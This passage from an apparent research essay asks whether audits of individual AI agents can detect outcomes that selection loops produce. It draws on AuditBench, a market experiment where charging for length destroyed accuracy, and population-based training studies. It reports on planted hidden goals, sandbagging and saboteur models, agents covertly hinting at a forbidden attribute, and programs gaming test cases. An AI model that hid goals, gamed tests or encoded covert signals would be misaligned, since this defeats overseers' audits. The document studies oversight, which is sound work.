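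It is unclear how far these percentages apply to real agents. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, so a stronger investigator would probably find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than one that developed more diffusely, and a trait that selection builds up over many generations could well develop diffusely.

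### Missing a goal and searching for one that isn't there

Every model in AuditBench has a behaviour for the investigator to find. When the investigator fails, it has missed that behaviour, and better tools should reduce the number of misses.

When a selection loop produces an outcome, audits can also come back clean because no agent has that outcome as a goal. Even a perfect tool would find no such goal, so raising the success rate on AuditBench from 58% to 100% would make no difference. An overseer who sees only the clean result can't tell whether the audit missed a goal or there was none to find.

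There is much less evidence about how the tools behave when there is nothing to find. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the investigator must always produce ten guesses. The few direct measurements include those on the control agents in *Spilling the Beans* and the two benign models in Anthropic's blind audit. Less encouragingly, Sheshadri and colleagues found that honesty steering often made models admit to misalignment they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Shenoy and colleagues report that AuditBench models with an introspection adapter attached said in 15.8% of responses that they were deliberately underperforming, though none had that behaviour planted.

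False alarms matter more when the population is large. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, an auditor who checks 1,000 agents with no hidden goals should expect about ten false confessions. Following them up would take time and reveal nothing about how the selection loop scores and replaces agents.

### The argument and its limits

The case against relying on clean audits can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

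1. An audit for goals tests what an agent represents or pursues.
2. A selection loop can change outcomes by changing which variants are present and how common they are.
3. This does not require any agent to represent the outcome.
4. Therefore, clean audits of every agent do not rule out that the loop is steering the population.

The second premise follows from the Price equation, and the spread of agents that skip safety checks was a worked example of it. The third premise needs only one real case, and Pilgrim and colleagues' market is one, because its agents never learned how it paid. The premise allows that selection may sometimes produce agents that do represent the outcome. Clean audits are still useful because they are evidence against a different danger, an agent deliberately working toward something harmful.

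Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, which they call "Simpson's paradox of safety". In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within every group vanishes or reverses in the combined data. The comparison fits the safety-check example well, because each variant's skip rate stays constant while the population's rises. Lin and colleagues also claim that evaluating agents in isolation cannot detect this kind of change, but there is a good reply to that.

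The reply is that the selected trait must be present in individual agents. If a population skips more checks than it used to, some of its agents must be skipping checks, and a test for that behaviour will reveal it. On this view, auditing for goals is a mistake, and an overseer should test behaviour instead.

Much of this is right. If agents behave the same way alone as they do in company, a population's average behaviour is just the average over its members, so someone who measured a trait in every agent in every generation would see the whole change. Real audits already do part of this, since many of the AuditBench behaviours are habits rather than goals. The first premise is therefore true only of audits in the narrow sense, and the argument doesn't apply to an overseer who measures the right trait often enough and tracks how common each variant is. But that overseer is monitoring a population,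 which is more than any single-agent audit does.

Behavioural tests of single agents can still miss the steering in three situations.

Sometimes an audit comes back clean because nobody tested for the trait. Tests cover only what their designers thought of, and designers worried about hidden goals tend to think of sabotage and deception. The automated probing in AuditBench started from 106 standard instructions, most of them about high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Given the resulting transcripts, the investigator agent spotted models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it spotted models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent relied too heavily on the transcripts and explored less on its own.

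An audit tests for a list of traits, but selection can spread traits that aren't on the list, including ones that seemed too ordinary to test for.

A trait can also be tolerable in one agent but harmful when common. Suppose 1,000 agents use a server that can handle 2,000 requests a second. When the server fails, a patient agent retries once a second and an impatient one five times a second. Impatient agents finish sooner on average, so they score better and spread. With 100 of them, the retries come to 1,400 a second and the server recovers. Once there are more than 250, the retries exceed 2,000 a second and the outage doesn't clear. An auditor who tests an impatient agent sees five retries a second however common such agents are, and has little reason to object while they are rare.

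Auditors could apply a stricter standard and ask whether each behaviour would be acceptable if every agent did it. That would catch the impatient agents, but the auditors would need to know how much load the server can handle. They can't learn this by testing individual agents, because it is a property of the system.

Finally, the audit may take place before the agents that matter exist. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) describes an evolving population as a sequence, $P_0 \to P_1 \to P_2 \to \cdots$, and points out that a safety property true of $P_0$ can fail later as inheritance, variation and selection change the population. An audit of the first generation covers only the variants already present. Each round of copying can add new ones, and a trait that is rare and harmless in the first generation can be typical by the tenth.

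The obvious remedy is to repeat the audit on each new agent, which is practical if the loop is small. The auditor in Anthropic's blind test spent up to two hours on five models, an average of up to 24 minutes each. At that pace, one person would need 32 hours to check the agents from all 80 iterations of a Darwin Gödel Machine run. Checking 6,000 agents, about the number of candidate programs in Klarna's search, would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Automated audits take much less human time, but in the same blind test the automated agent missed two of the three saboteurs when it worked alone.

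### Groups that go wrong without selection

Groups of agents can also behave badly because the agents influence one another, even when nobody scores or replaces them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told agents which of two opinions the others held and asked them to choose. For more than 60% of the opinion pairs tested with the model Gemma 3 27B, their theory predicts that a group can get stuck on the opinion it would not have reached from an even start. They call this misalignment, although the opinion may be harmless. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated pairs of agents trying to settle on the same word. Interaction could strengthen the agents' initial preference, create one where there was none or reverse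 it, and in one case the reversal happened only in groups of six or more. In both studies the same agents remain throughout and change their choices after learning what others chose, so auditors can look for the effect by testing agents in groups of realistic size. Agents in a selection loop may have no contact with each other, as in the arithmetic market, and testing them together would then reveal nothing more than testing them separately.

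## A market experiment in which selection for low cost destroyed accuracy

In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues published an experiment with an arithmetic market in which altered copies of profitable agents replace bankrupt ones. When the market charged agents for the length of their output, the share of correct answers fell from 37% to 10% in 25 rounds. The payment rule did not favour wrong answers over right ones, and no agent knew the rule. The experiment is the most direct evidence so far that a selection loop can move a population toward an outcome that none of its members pursues.

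### Two markets and a control

The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts. They had no memory and received no feedback, so none could adapt to the market during its lifetime. Any change in the population's average therefore had to come from replacing agents, apart from the effects of chance and the difficulty of each round's question.

Agents earned 100 units for every answer. The accuracy market fined them 500 units for each error, while the token market charged them 1 unit per token of output. At the start, the two markets put almost equal pressure on the average agent. In the accuracy market, an agent that was right 37% of the time would pay an average of 315 units a round in fines, for a net loss of 215. In the token market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens a round would lose 209. Either agent would use up its starting balance of 1,000 units in the fifth round.

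The researchers ran both markets and the neutral control, with its random removal and copying, ten times each. All three conditions used the same ten sets of questions. The 30 runs produced 15,000 answers from 1,751 agents.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
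| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy rose in all ten runs of the accuracy market, and no run of the token market ended more accurate than it began. The runs are only a modest test of whether the loop reaches the same outcome from different starting points, because every starting population consisted of rewrites of the same prompt.

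Replacement was slower in the accuracy market, probably because the agents there became profitable. An agent that is right 94% of the time earns an average of 70 units a round after fines. In the token market, agents broke even only if they kept their answers to 100 tokens, and the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end. Accuracy there might have fallen further in a longer run, though it was already down to 10%.

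In eight of the ten token-market runs, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral control, which replaced agents at almost exactly the same rate, so turnover alone is unlikely to explain the loss of lineages.

The surviving prompts are in plain English, so anyone can read what changed. One from the token market contains the line "You are a silent calculator", and others forbid any reasoning or explanation. Late prompts in the accuracy market include instructions like "Double-check your calculations". The researchers picked these fragments as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common such wording was.

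### Separating selection from biased copying

Accuracy in the neutral control rose by 29 percentage points, although right answers had no effect on which agents stayed in the population or were copied. Neither this rise nor the rise in token use is statistically significant after correction for twelve comparisons (p = 0.117 for accuracy). But ten runs are too few to rule out a sizeable bias, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't claim to have done so. Average accuracy and token use both moved in the direction of more elaborate answers, as one would expect if Sonnet 4.6 tends to add instructions when it rewrites a prompt.

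This drift changes how much of each market's result we should attribute to selection. In the accuracy market, accuracy rose 57 points but finished only 27 points above the control. Comparing with the control makes the effect larger in the token market, where accuracy fell 27 points from its starting level but finished 57 points below the control. Selection there may have had to overcome a copying bias towards higher accuracy.

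The control estimates the second term of the Price equation, the change that copying introduces. Subtracting the control's result from a market's isolates selection only roughly. The accuracy market replaced fewer than half as many agents as the control, so copying had fewer chances to change its prompts, and the 27-point difference may understate the effect of selection. The bias from copying could also depend on the parent prompt, since a model may treat a prompt that demands silence differently from one that asks for rigour.

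Agents in the accuracy market wrote longer answers by the end, but not significantly longer than agents in the control (p = 0.212). Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute the other three market changes to selection but leave open whether selection caused this one.

An earlier experiment shows how hard it is to interpret a selection loop without a control. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of twelve agents played a game in which a player could give resources to another, who received twice the amount. The richer half survived each generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Donations grew by an average of 4.35% a generation in the best of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but shrank by 1.65% in the best run with GPT-4o.

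Selection may have favoured generosity among the Claude agents and meanness among the GPT-4o agents, but biased copying could also have produced this difference. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes say they would need a further experiment to rule out biased copying. Their agents also knew the rules and that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for selection.

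Results from a control run with one model and one rewriting instruction may not apply to another. Gurkan and colleagues found that chains of program edits kept returning to the same structures. This narrowing persisted across 50 wordings of the instruction and several models, but its speed depended on both the wording and the model. They also cite work in which models repeatedly rewrote one another's text, and traits such as toxicity and positivity settled toward stable levels without selection. An overseer would therefore need to run a neutral control with the same copying model and instruction as the loop being examined.

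### Why charging for length lowered accuracy

Accuracy and token use vary together across agents, so selecting for one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents the correlation is 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation is about as strong in the neutral control (0.78) as in the two markets, so selection did not create it.

Accuracy probably fell because language models are better at multi-step calculations when they write out their working. The researchers had switched off extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it replies, so any working had to appear in the output, where the token market charged for it.

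The Price equation makes the connection precise. Let an agent's accuracy be $a = c + bt + e$, where $t$ is its tokens per answer, $b$ is the average gain in accuracy from one more token, $c$ is a constant and $e$ is everything else that affects accuracy. Selection on accuracy then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, a) = b\,\mathrm{Cov}(w, t) + \mathrm{Cov}(w, e)$$

Fitness in the token market depends on token use and luck, so the last term should be close to zero. Selection for shorter answers makes $\mathrm{Cov}(w, t)$ negative, and because $b$ is positive, accuracy falls too.

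The straight line relating tokens to accuracy is a simplification. The token market lost about 18 points of accuracy for every 100 tokens it saved, while the accuracy market gained about 44 points for every 100 tokens it added. These figures include the effects of copying. The relationship may also flatten at the bottom because accuracy can't go below zero.

A correlation of 0.82 also leaves about a third of the variation in accuracy unexplained by length, so some agents were more accurate than others that wrote just as much. A selection loop that scored both accuracy and length could have favoured them.

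Models can often write much less with little loss of accuracy. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, gave models mathematics questions with 31 different instructions about how to reason. On one set of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 81% right with an average of 324 tokens when it worked step by step. It got 77% right with 130 tokens when told to use only numbers or equations, and 48% right with 8 tokens when it gave only the final answer.

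Lee and colleagues found that most questions have a minimum answer length, below which a model usually fails regardless of its reasoning style. Whether an answer exceeded that length predicted success about 90% of the time or better. They tested older models on different questions, but a similar threshold could explain why accuracy fell so far in the token market. The market pushed agents toward 100 tokens, which may be too few to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract the results. With a higher payment per answer, selection might have removed only unnecessary words.

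Dairy farming is a much larger example of correlated traits, and it too has an unselected control. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019), in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, report that 40 years of selection for milk raised a cow's annual yield by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. Over the same period, cows began taking about 30 days longer to conceive. Breeders had not been selecting for low fertility, and they had no genetic evaluation for fertility until 2003.

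The University of Minnesota had kept a line of Holsteins without selection since 1964, under the same conditions as a selected line. Neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected cows, so feed and housing can't be the main cause of the decline in fertility. Most countries now include fertility in the index they use to choose breeding animals, which has slowed the decline, according to *New composite traits for joint improvement of milk and fertility trait*.

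### What an auditor would have found

Pilgrim and colleagues didn't audit their agents, so we can only infer from the experiment's design and the published prompts what an audit would have found.

If an auditor asked a late token-market agent about its aims, the agent would probably say, honestly, that it answers arithmetic questions quickly and without comment. It had no information about charges or bankruptcy, so it had no plan to stay solvent that an interview or a tool that reads activations could find. There is also no sign that the agents wanted to be wrong, since an agent instructed to stay silent still has the task of submitting the right number.

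Brevity is a less clear case. Selection had spread prompts that tell an agent not to write a single word, which gives the agent something close to a goal of writing little. An auditor could find that goal by reading the prompts, but could not learn from them why such instructions had become common. Each prompt describes a way of answering questions, not a way of lowering the market's costs.

An accuracy test, repeated over time, would have exposed the collapse. If an auditor gave each of the twenty agents one question, about seven should answer correctly in the first round and about two in the last. The reply that behavioural tests can detect such a problem is therefore correct in this case. A single test would show only that the agents were bad at arithmetic, which was already true in the first round.

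Smaller losses are harder to detect, as Anthropic found in April 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. The company had added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Engineers made this change deliberately, not through selection. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing found no loss of quality. While investigating user complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it. A selection loop that gradually shortened answers could produce a series of losses this small.

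Arithmetic is also unusually easy to check. Pilgrim and colleagues expect inaccurate agents to do badly in markets where customers verify the work, but point out that in some fields nobody can or nobody does. In those fields, an accuracy test is either unavailable or has to wait until the errors cause trouble.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that an audit for goals could find nothing wrong while accuracy collapsed, but not the stronger claim that tests of individual agents would miss the change.

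### How far the result extends

Pilgrim and colleagues present their market as one set of conditions sufficient for AI agents to evolve, and the result is not an estimate of how often this happens. They used one model and one kind of question. In a pilot, they adjusted the mutation instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. They chose five-digit numbers because the pilot agents got about half of those questions right, which left room for accuracy to rise or fall. With easier questions, agents might have stayed accurate without writing out any working, and charging for tokens might then have done less harm.

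One market had a fine and no token charge, and the other had a token charge and no fine, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either rule. The neutral control had neither, and its accuracy did not collapse. The missing fine therefore can't be the whole explanation for the collapse, but it may have been necessary for it.

Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both accuracy and token use. A rough calculation from their averages suggests that the original fine would be large enough to protect accuracy. Under both rules, an agent with 94% accuracy and 443 tokens per answer would lose 373 units a round, while one with 10% accuracy and 160 tokens would lose 510. The market would have to pay more per answer to keep either agent solvent, but the accurate one would last longer and rank higher as a potential parent. An agent between the two might do better still, and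 only an experiment could show where the population would settle.

The agents also never traded or communicated with one another. The researchers excluded interaction to rule out strategy and collusion, so the experiment didn't test what happens when agents learn from competition, including whether they learn to deceive.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment or a reply to it. The closest independent work is *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built to solve problems rather than to study selection. As in the experiment, the agents share a fixed language model and differ mainly in their prompts. They bid for the right to take the next step on a task, and each winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Correct results bring in money from outside. The system removes bankrupt agents and makes altered copies of rich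 ones.

With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Sonnet, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run and averaged 43.9% across runs. When Qi and colleagues stopped rich agents from leaving copies, the average score on a set of financial research questions fell from 52.5% to 33.5%. Bankruptcy and copying can evidently raise accuracy in other models when the market pays for correct results. But this system doesn't isolate selection as the arithmetic market does, because the model that writes replacements for bankrupt agents tries to correct their mistakes, and there is no control with random removal and copying. Qi and colleagues also didn't test a charge for output length, so the evidence for the collapse in accuracy still comes from ten runs with one model.

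## Training populations that exploit effects their learners ignore

The agents in the arithmetic market learned nothing during a run, so learning could not counteract selection. Some machine-learning systems train a group of learners while also selecting among them, and the two processes can favour opposite behaviours. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They trained learners to maximise only their immediate reward, and learners trained alone did so. When the researchers added a selection loop to the training of the same kind of learner, populations often gave up immediate reward and earned more later.

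Krueger and colleagues' motivating case was news recommendation. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, but the score also rises if hard-to-predict readers leave the service. The paper uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that a learner's outputs cause in its own input data. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes near-crashes rarer.

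### Population-based training

The selection loop in these experiments is population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced as a way to tune hyperparameters. These are the settings that govern training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually fix them in advance and start again if they chose badly. Population-based training adjusts them during a single run. In the version that Krueger and colleagues describe, it works like this:

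1. Several learners train in parallel with different hyperparameters.
2. After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, a program scores every learner.
3. The program overwrites the worst 20% of learners, both weights and hyperparameters, with copies of learners from the best 20%.
4. It changes the hyperparameters slightly at random, and training resumes.

Each learner trains in the inner loop, and the outer loop scores and copies the learners. The program copies the weights, so a copied learner keeps everything its parent had learned. This means the outer loop can select for behaviour itself, whereas a tuning method that passed on only a good learning rate could affect behaviour indirectly at most. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical paper, supports treating the outer loop as selection. It shows that when learning is much faster than copying, the population's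 hyperparameters follow an equation with one part for selection and one for mutation.

Jaderberg and colleagues point out that the score used for copying can differ from the quantity the learners train on, though the two should be correlated. In Krueger and colleagues' reinforcement learning tests, however, both loops use the same reward, so the designers add the copying without changing how they measure success.

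Population-based training became known through its use in games, including StarCraft II, and developers have seldom used it on language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) did so in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, training eight learners at a time and replacing those that fell far behind with copies of stronger ones. On four benchmarks of reasoning and tool use, the populations did better than eight learners trained separately with the same amount of compute.

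### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues use four terms for incentives, none of which implies that a learner wants anything. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's performance. It is revealed to the learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner actually shows the behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

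The news recommender has an incentive to drive away readers who are harder to predict than others. If its training rule gives it credit only for the current click, the incentive stays hidden, because a reader's departure affects only later clicks. An outer loop that compares learners can reveal the incentive, because a learner with a more predictable audience scores better at the next comparison. The population may still fail to pursue it, for example because working out which articles drive readers away is too hard.

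A learner that doesn't pursue an incentive may be unable to, so it is hard to show that the incentive is hidden from it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", environments simple enough that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

In the reinforcement-learning test, a learner chooses at every step whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on that choice and on its own previous one:

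| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the current reward by 1/2 but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore receives 0 per step, and one that always defects receives −1/2.

The learner has one parameter, which sets its probability of defecting, and it cannot observe its previous choice. It trains with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when good rewards follow it. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor, the weight on future rewards, to zero, so that only the immediate reward counts. They want the learner to defect, because this shows that it is ignoring its effect on later steps, so it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

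Learners trained alone almost always passed. But large populations often failed when population-based training was the outer loop, even though the program scored each learner only on its reward in the last step of the interval.

A short calculation shows why even that score favours cooperators. If a learner cooperates with probability $p_{\text{before}}$ on one step and $p_{\text{now}}$ on the next, its average reward on the second step is

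$$\bar r = p_{\text{before}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{now}} - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

REINFORCE adjusts only the current choice, and the reward falls as $p_{\text{now}}$ rises, so training pushes each learner toward defecting. The outer loop compares whole learners, and one that cooperates often now very probably did so a step ago. If both probabilities equal $p$, the average reward is $\bar r = \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which rises with $p$. The covariance between score and cooperation in the Price equation is therefore positive, so selection pushes the population toward cooperating.

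Suppose half of a large population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10%. A learner scores 0 or better only if it cooperated on its previous choice, as 90% of the first group and 10% of the second did. The top score of 1/2 goes to learners that have just switched from cooperating to defecting, which make up 9% of each group. If the program overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, the share of frequent cooperators rises from 50% to about 61% in one round.

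Between rounds, REINFORCE trains every learner back toward defecting, so the result depends on how strong and how frequent selection is. Krueger and colleagues expected shorter intervals between rounds to produce more failures, because the outer loop acts more often, and they found this in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Larger populations also failed more. They are more likely to contain an exceptionally cooperative learner, which copying can spread.

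The second unit test uses prediction instead of rewards. At each step a learner guesses two numbers that both average zero, so guessing zero for each gives the smallest expected error on that step. But if the second guess is above 0.5, the first number will be zero on the next step. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and removes the first number's variance from the next one, so it lowers long-run error if that variance is more than 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent passed this test too, but large populations with an outer loop often failed it.

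### Failures with a one-step interval

Populations also failed when the interval was a single step, so the outer loop's longer period of operation cannot fully explain the failures.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0, with no training between rounds of copying. One of them switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the program replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. On the next step the new copy earns 1/2, because its predecessor in that environment had cooperated, but the original defector now earns −1/2. If we carry the example further, both defectors earn −1/2 on the third step while the three cooperators still earn 0. The program then starts replacing defectors with copies of cooperators, and by the sixth step all five learners are cooperating again. The defectors' advantage is brief because they earn a positive reward only when the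 previous action in their environment was to cooperate.

The researchers therefore suggest two mechanisms. An outer loop may optimise over a longer period, or it may pick up the correlation between how a learner behaves now and the situation its earlier behaviour created. They tested each separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the sum of rewards over the interval, learners still came to cooperate, but only if the interval was longer than one step.

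The experiment on the correlation used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. If the previous choice were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But this learner repeats its preferred action most of the time, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting. Its reward estimates for the two actions can then become almost equal. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

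That rate overstates the danger. Across all 30 runs, including those five, ten failed. The failures also depended on starting the learner with a memory of being punished for defecting and with its previous choice set to "cooperate". Without a setup like this, it always learned to defect. The result still shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, even without selection.

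People who use population-based training to tune models tend to have the opposite complaint. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) describes the method as greedy, because it selects on performance over one interval and can eliminate settings that would have done better in the long run. Both descriptions are correct, because an interval is short compared with a whole training run but long compared with a single action.

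### A recommender that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the program draws a user, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The simulation makes users more interested in whatever topic the recommender shows them, and more likely to return if they liked the top article. The recommender is a small neural network trained only to predict the next click.

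Twenty learners each had their own copy of the same starting audience. Every ten steps, the program replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate. This outer loop did not change the hyperparameters, so it only performed selection. The researchers ran 20 trials with the outer loop and 20 without, using matched random seeds.

With selection, accuracy rose faster. Users' interests and the mix of people using the service also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. A single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

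Faster learning could also explain these results. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topic, which strengthens their interest in it, so anything that speeds up learning will also speed up the drift. To allow for this, Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same level of accuracy. The selected learners had changed their audiences more than the others had at accuracies above 60%, but less at accuracies below that. This is suggestive, but holding accuracy constant is awkward because accuracy is partly a result of the drift. The researchers did not run a neutral control with random copying, which would have helped.

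Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) provide better evidence in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They repeated the simulation with 100 random seeds and changed the score that decides which learners to copy. In one version, the program scored each recommender as if its users' interests had never changed, so changing those interests could not improve its chances of being copied. Interests then drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy, which indicates that selection caused some of the original drift. Changes in who used the service continued as before. This was intended, because the altered score still let recommenders benefit from building loyalty.

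The drift slowed but did not stop. Even recommendations chosen at random caused some drift, because users in the simulation always grow more interested in what they see. Removing the incentive to change users makes a system safe only if the changes it still causes are harmless.

Other researchers have studied recommenders whose own training objective includes future rewards. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that ordinary Q-learning can learn to shift simulated users' preferences. An auditor is more likely to find the incentive in such a system, because the training rule gives credit for later clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a check that doesn't depend on where the incentive lies. Before releasing a new recommender, developers would use records of past behaviour to predict how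 it would change its users.

### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. For example, with ten learners and ten copies of the environment, every learner moves to a different copy after each step. When a learner cooperates, it improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place.

When learners rotate between environments, $p_{\text{before}}$ in the formula for the average reward belongs to another learner. A learner's own behaviour then affects its score only through $-\tfrac{1}{2}p_{\text{now}}$, so selection favours defectors, as training already does. There must be more learners than steps in the interval. Otherwise, a learner will return to an environment it has improved before the program scores that learner. In both unit tests, rotation reduced cooperation almost to the level of learners trained alone. The main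 exception was a population of ten with a one-step interval, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues found that combining rotation with selection had no significant effect on the drift in users' interests in the recommender. They think rotation is unsuitable for this setting because the audiences grow apart, so the best recommendation for one is no longer the best for another. In the later simulation with 100 seeds, rotation slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift. But exposure to varied audiences eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests ended up drifting further than without rotation.

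### What a short-sighted objective does not establish

Suppose an auditor examines one of the prisoner's dilemma learners before it joins a population. The auditor correctly finds that the training rule puts no weight on future rewards and that the learner defects when trained alone. These findings don't show that a population of such learners will ignore its effects on later steps, because the training rule describes only the inner loop. The outer loop, which selects among learners, can produce cooperation instead.

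Auditing the learners after training is more informative. Each learner consists of one number, from which an auditor can tell that it cooperates. But a single number can't represent the next step or a plan to improve it, so a search for far-sighted goals would find none. The recommender is harder to audit, because a test on a fixed set of users would show only that it predicts clicks well. An auditor would need records of the users over time to see the drift, and a comparison with learners that had not gone through the outer loop to attribute the drift to selection.

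The distinction matters because some researchers have proposed short-sighted training as a safety measure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train language-model agents on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks. In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests that bad code could pass, while the short-sighted method did not. Their paper, *MONA*, says that the method removes the incentive for such multi-step tricks but does not guarantee that agents won't use them.

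The same paper shows how the incentive can return. An agent had to rewrite loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one from the rewritten text alone. In one variant, the approval score for the rewriting step was based on the outcome observed after a separate, fixed model made the decision. The agent then learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its text. Outcomes would also influence training if a developer trained several agents with the short-sighted method and then copied those whose finished tasks scored best. The paper didn't test such an outer loop, but the 2020 experiments are a reason to test one before relying on the method.

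There is less evidence about language models than about these toy learners. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a follow-up post by an author of the 2020 paper, discusses using the prisoner's dilemma test to examine language models. One commenter objected that it is hard to tell a model's own behaviour from that of a character it is simulating. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studied a loop in which a language model proposes programs for graphics chips and each new program replaces the current one only if it scores higher. Selection alone led to programs that exploited the particular test cases, without anyone needing to intend it.

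Xu and colleagues' populations of language models had little opportunity to do what the recommenders did. The validation tasks used to choose which models to copy were fixed in advance, so a model could not make later tasks easier through its handling of earlier ones. The incentive that Krueger and colleagues call hidden was therefore absent. It would be present if a company scored its models on ratings from live users, because the models could alter those users' expectations.

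## Whether strong selection gives agents goals that audits can find

A learner with one parameter cannot represent a plan, and the agents in the arithmetic market had too little information to make one. A sceptic can reply that loops like these are also too weak to be dangerous. On this view, a loop could do serious harm only by producing agents that succeed at hard tasks in unfamiliar settings. Such agents would need goals, so auditing each one would reveal what the loop had produced.

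There is a good theoretical case for part of this reply, but it applies much better to some loops than to others. The goal an audit finds may also differ from the outcome the loop favours.

### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training produces a model that is itself an optimiser. It uses "optimiser" only for a model that searches through possible plans and scores them against an objective represented inside it.

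"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the base optimiser and uses the term mesa-optimiser for a trained model that does its own search. Its main example is evolution, which favoured organisms that left descendants. Most organisms, such as plants, respond to their surroundings in fixed ways. Humans make plans, but often for goals other than having descendants, and some decide not to have children.

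This kind of mismatch can arise because the base optimiser scores only behaviour. Suppose a developer trains an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. An agent that aims to reach doors scores the same as one that aims to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent will navigate skilfully to the furniture.

Selection may favour agents that pursue a simple goal correlated with the selection criterion over agents that pursue the criterion itself. An agent that aims directly at food, for example, doesn't have to work out how each meal affects its number of descendants, so it can spend more effort on finding food.

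### When foresight beats fixed habits

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when selection should favour search. Suppose a training process can apply $P$ bits of selection, and the agent will face $N$ kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. If all the selection goes into fixed habits, each situation gets $P/N$ bits. The process can instead spend $f(x)$ bits on building an agent that does $x$ bits of searching for itself whenever it acts. The total for each situation is then

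$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Search does better than habits alone when $N$ is greater than $f(x)/x$. For example, let $P$ be 100 and suppose that an agent capable of 10 bits of search takes 60 bits to build. With two kinds of situation, habits alone provide 50 bits for each kind, and the searching agent provides 30. With twenty kinds, habits provide 5 bits for each and the searching agent provides 12. The two are equal at six kinds.

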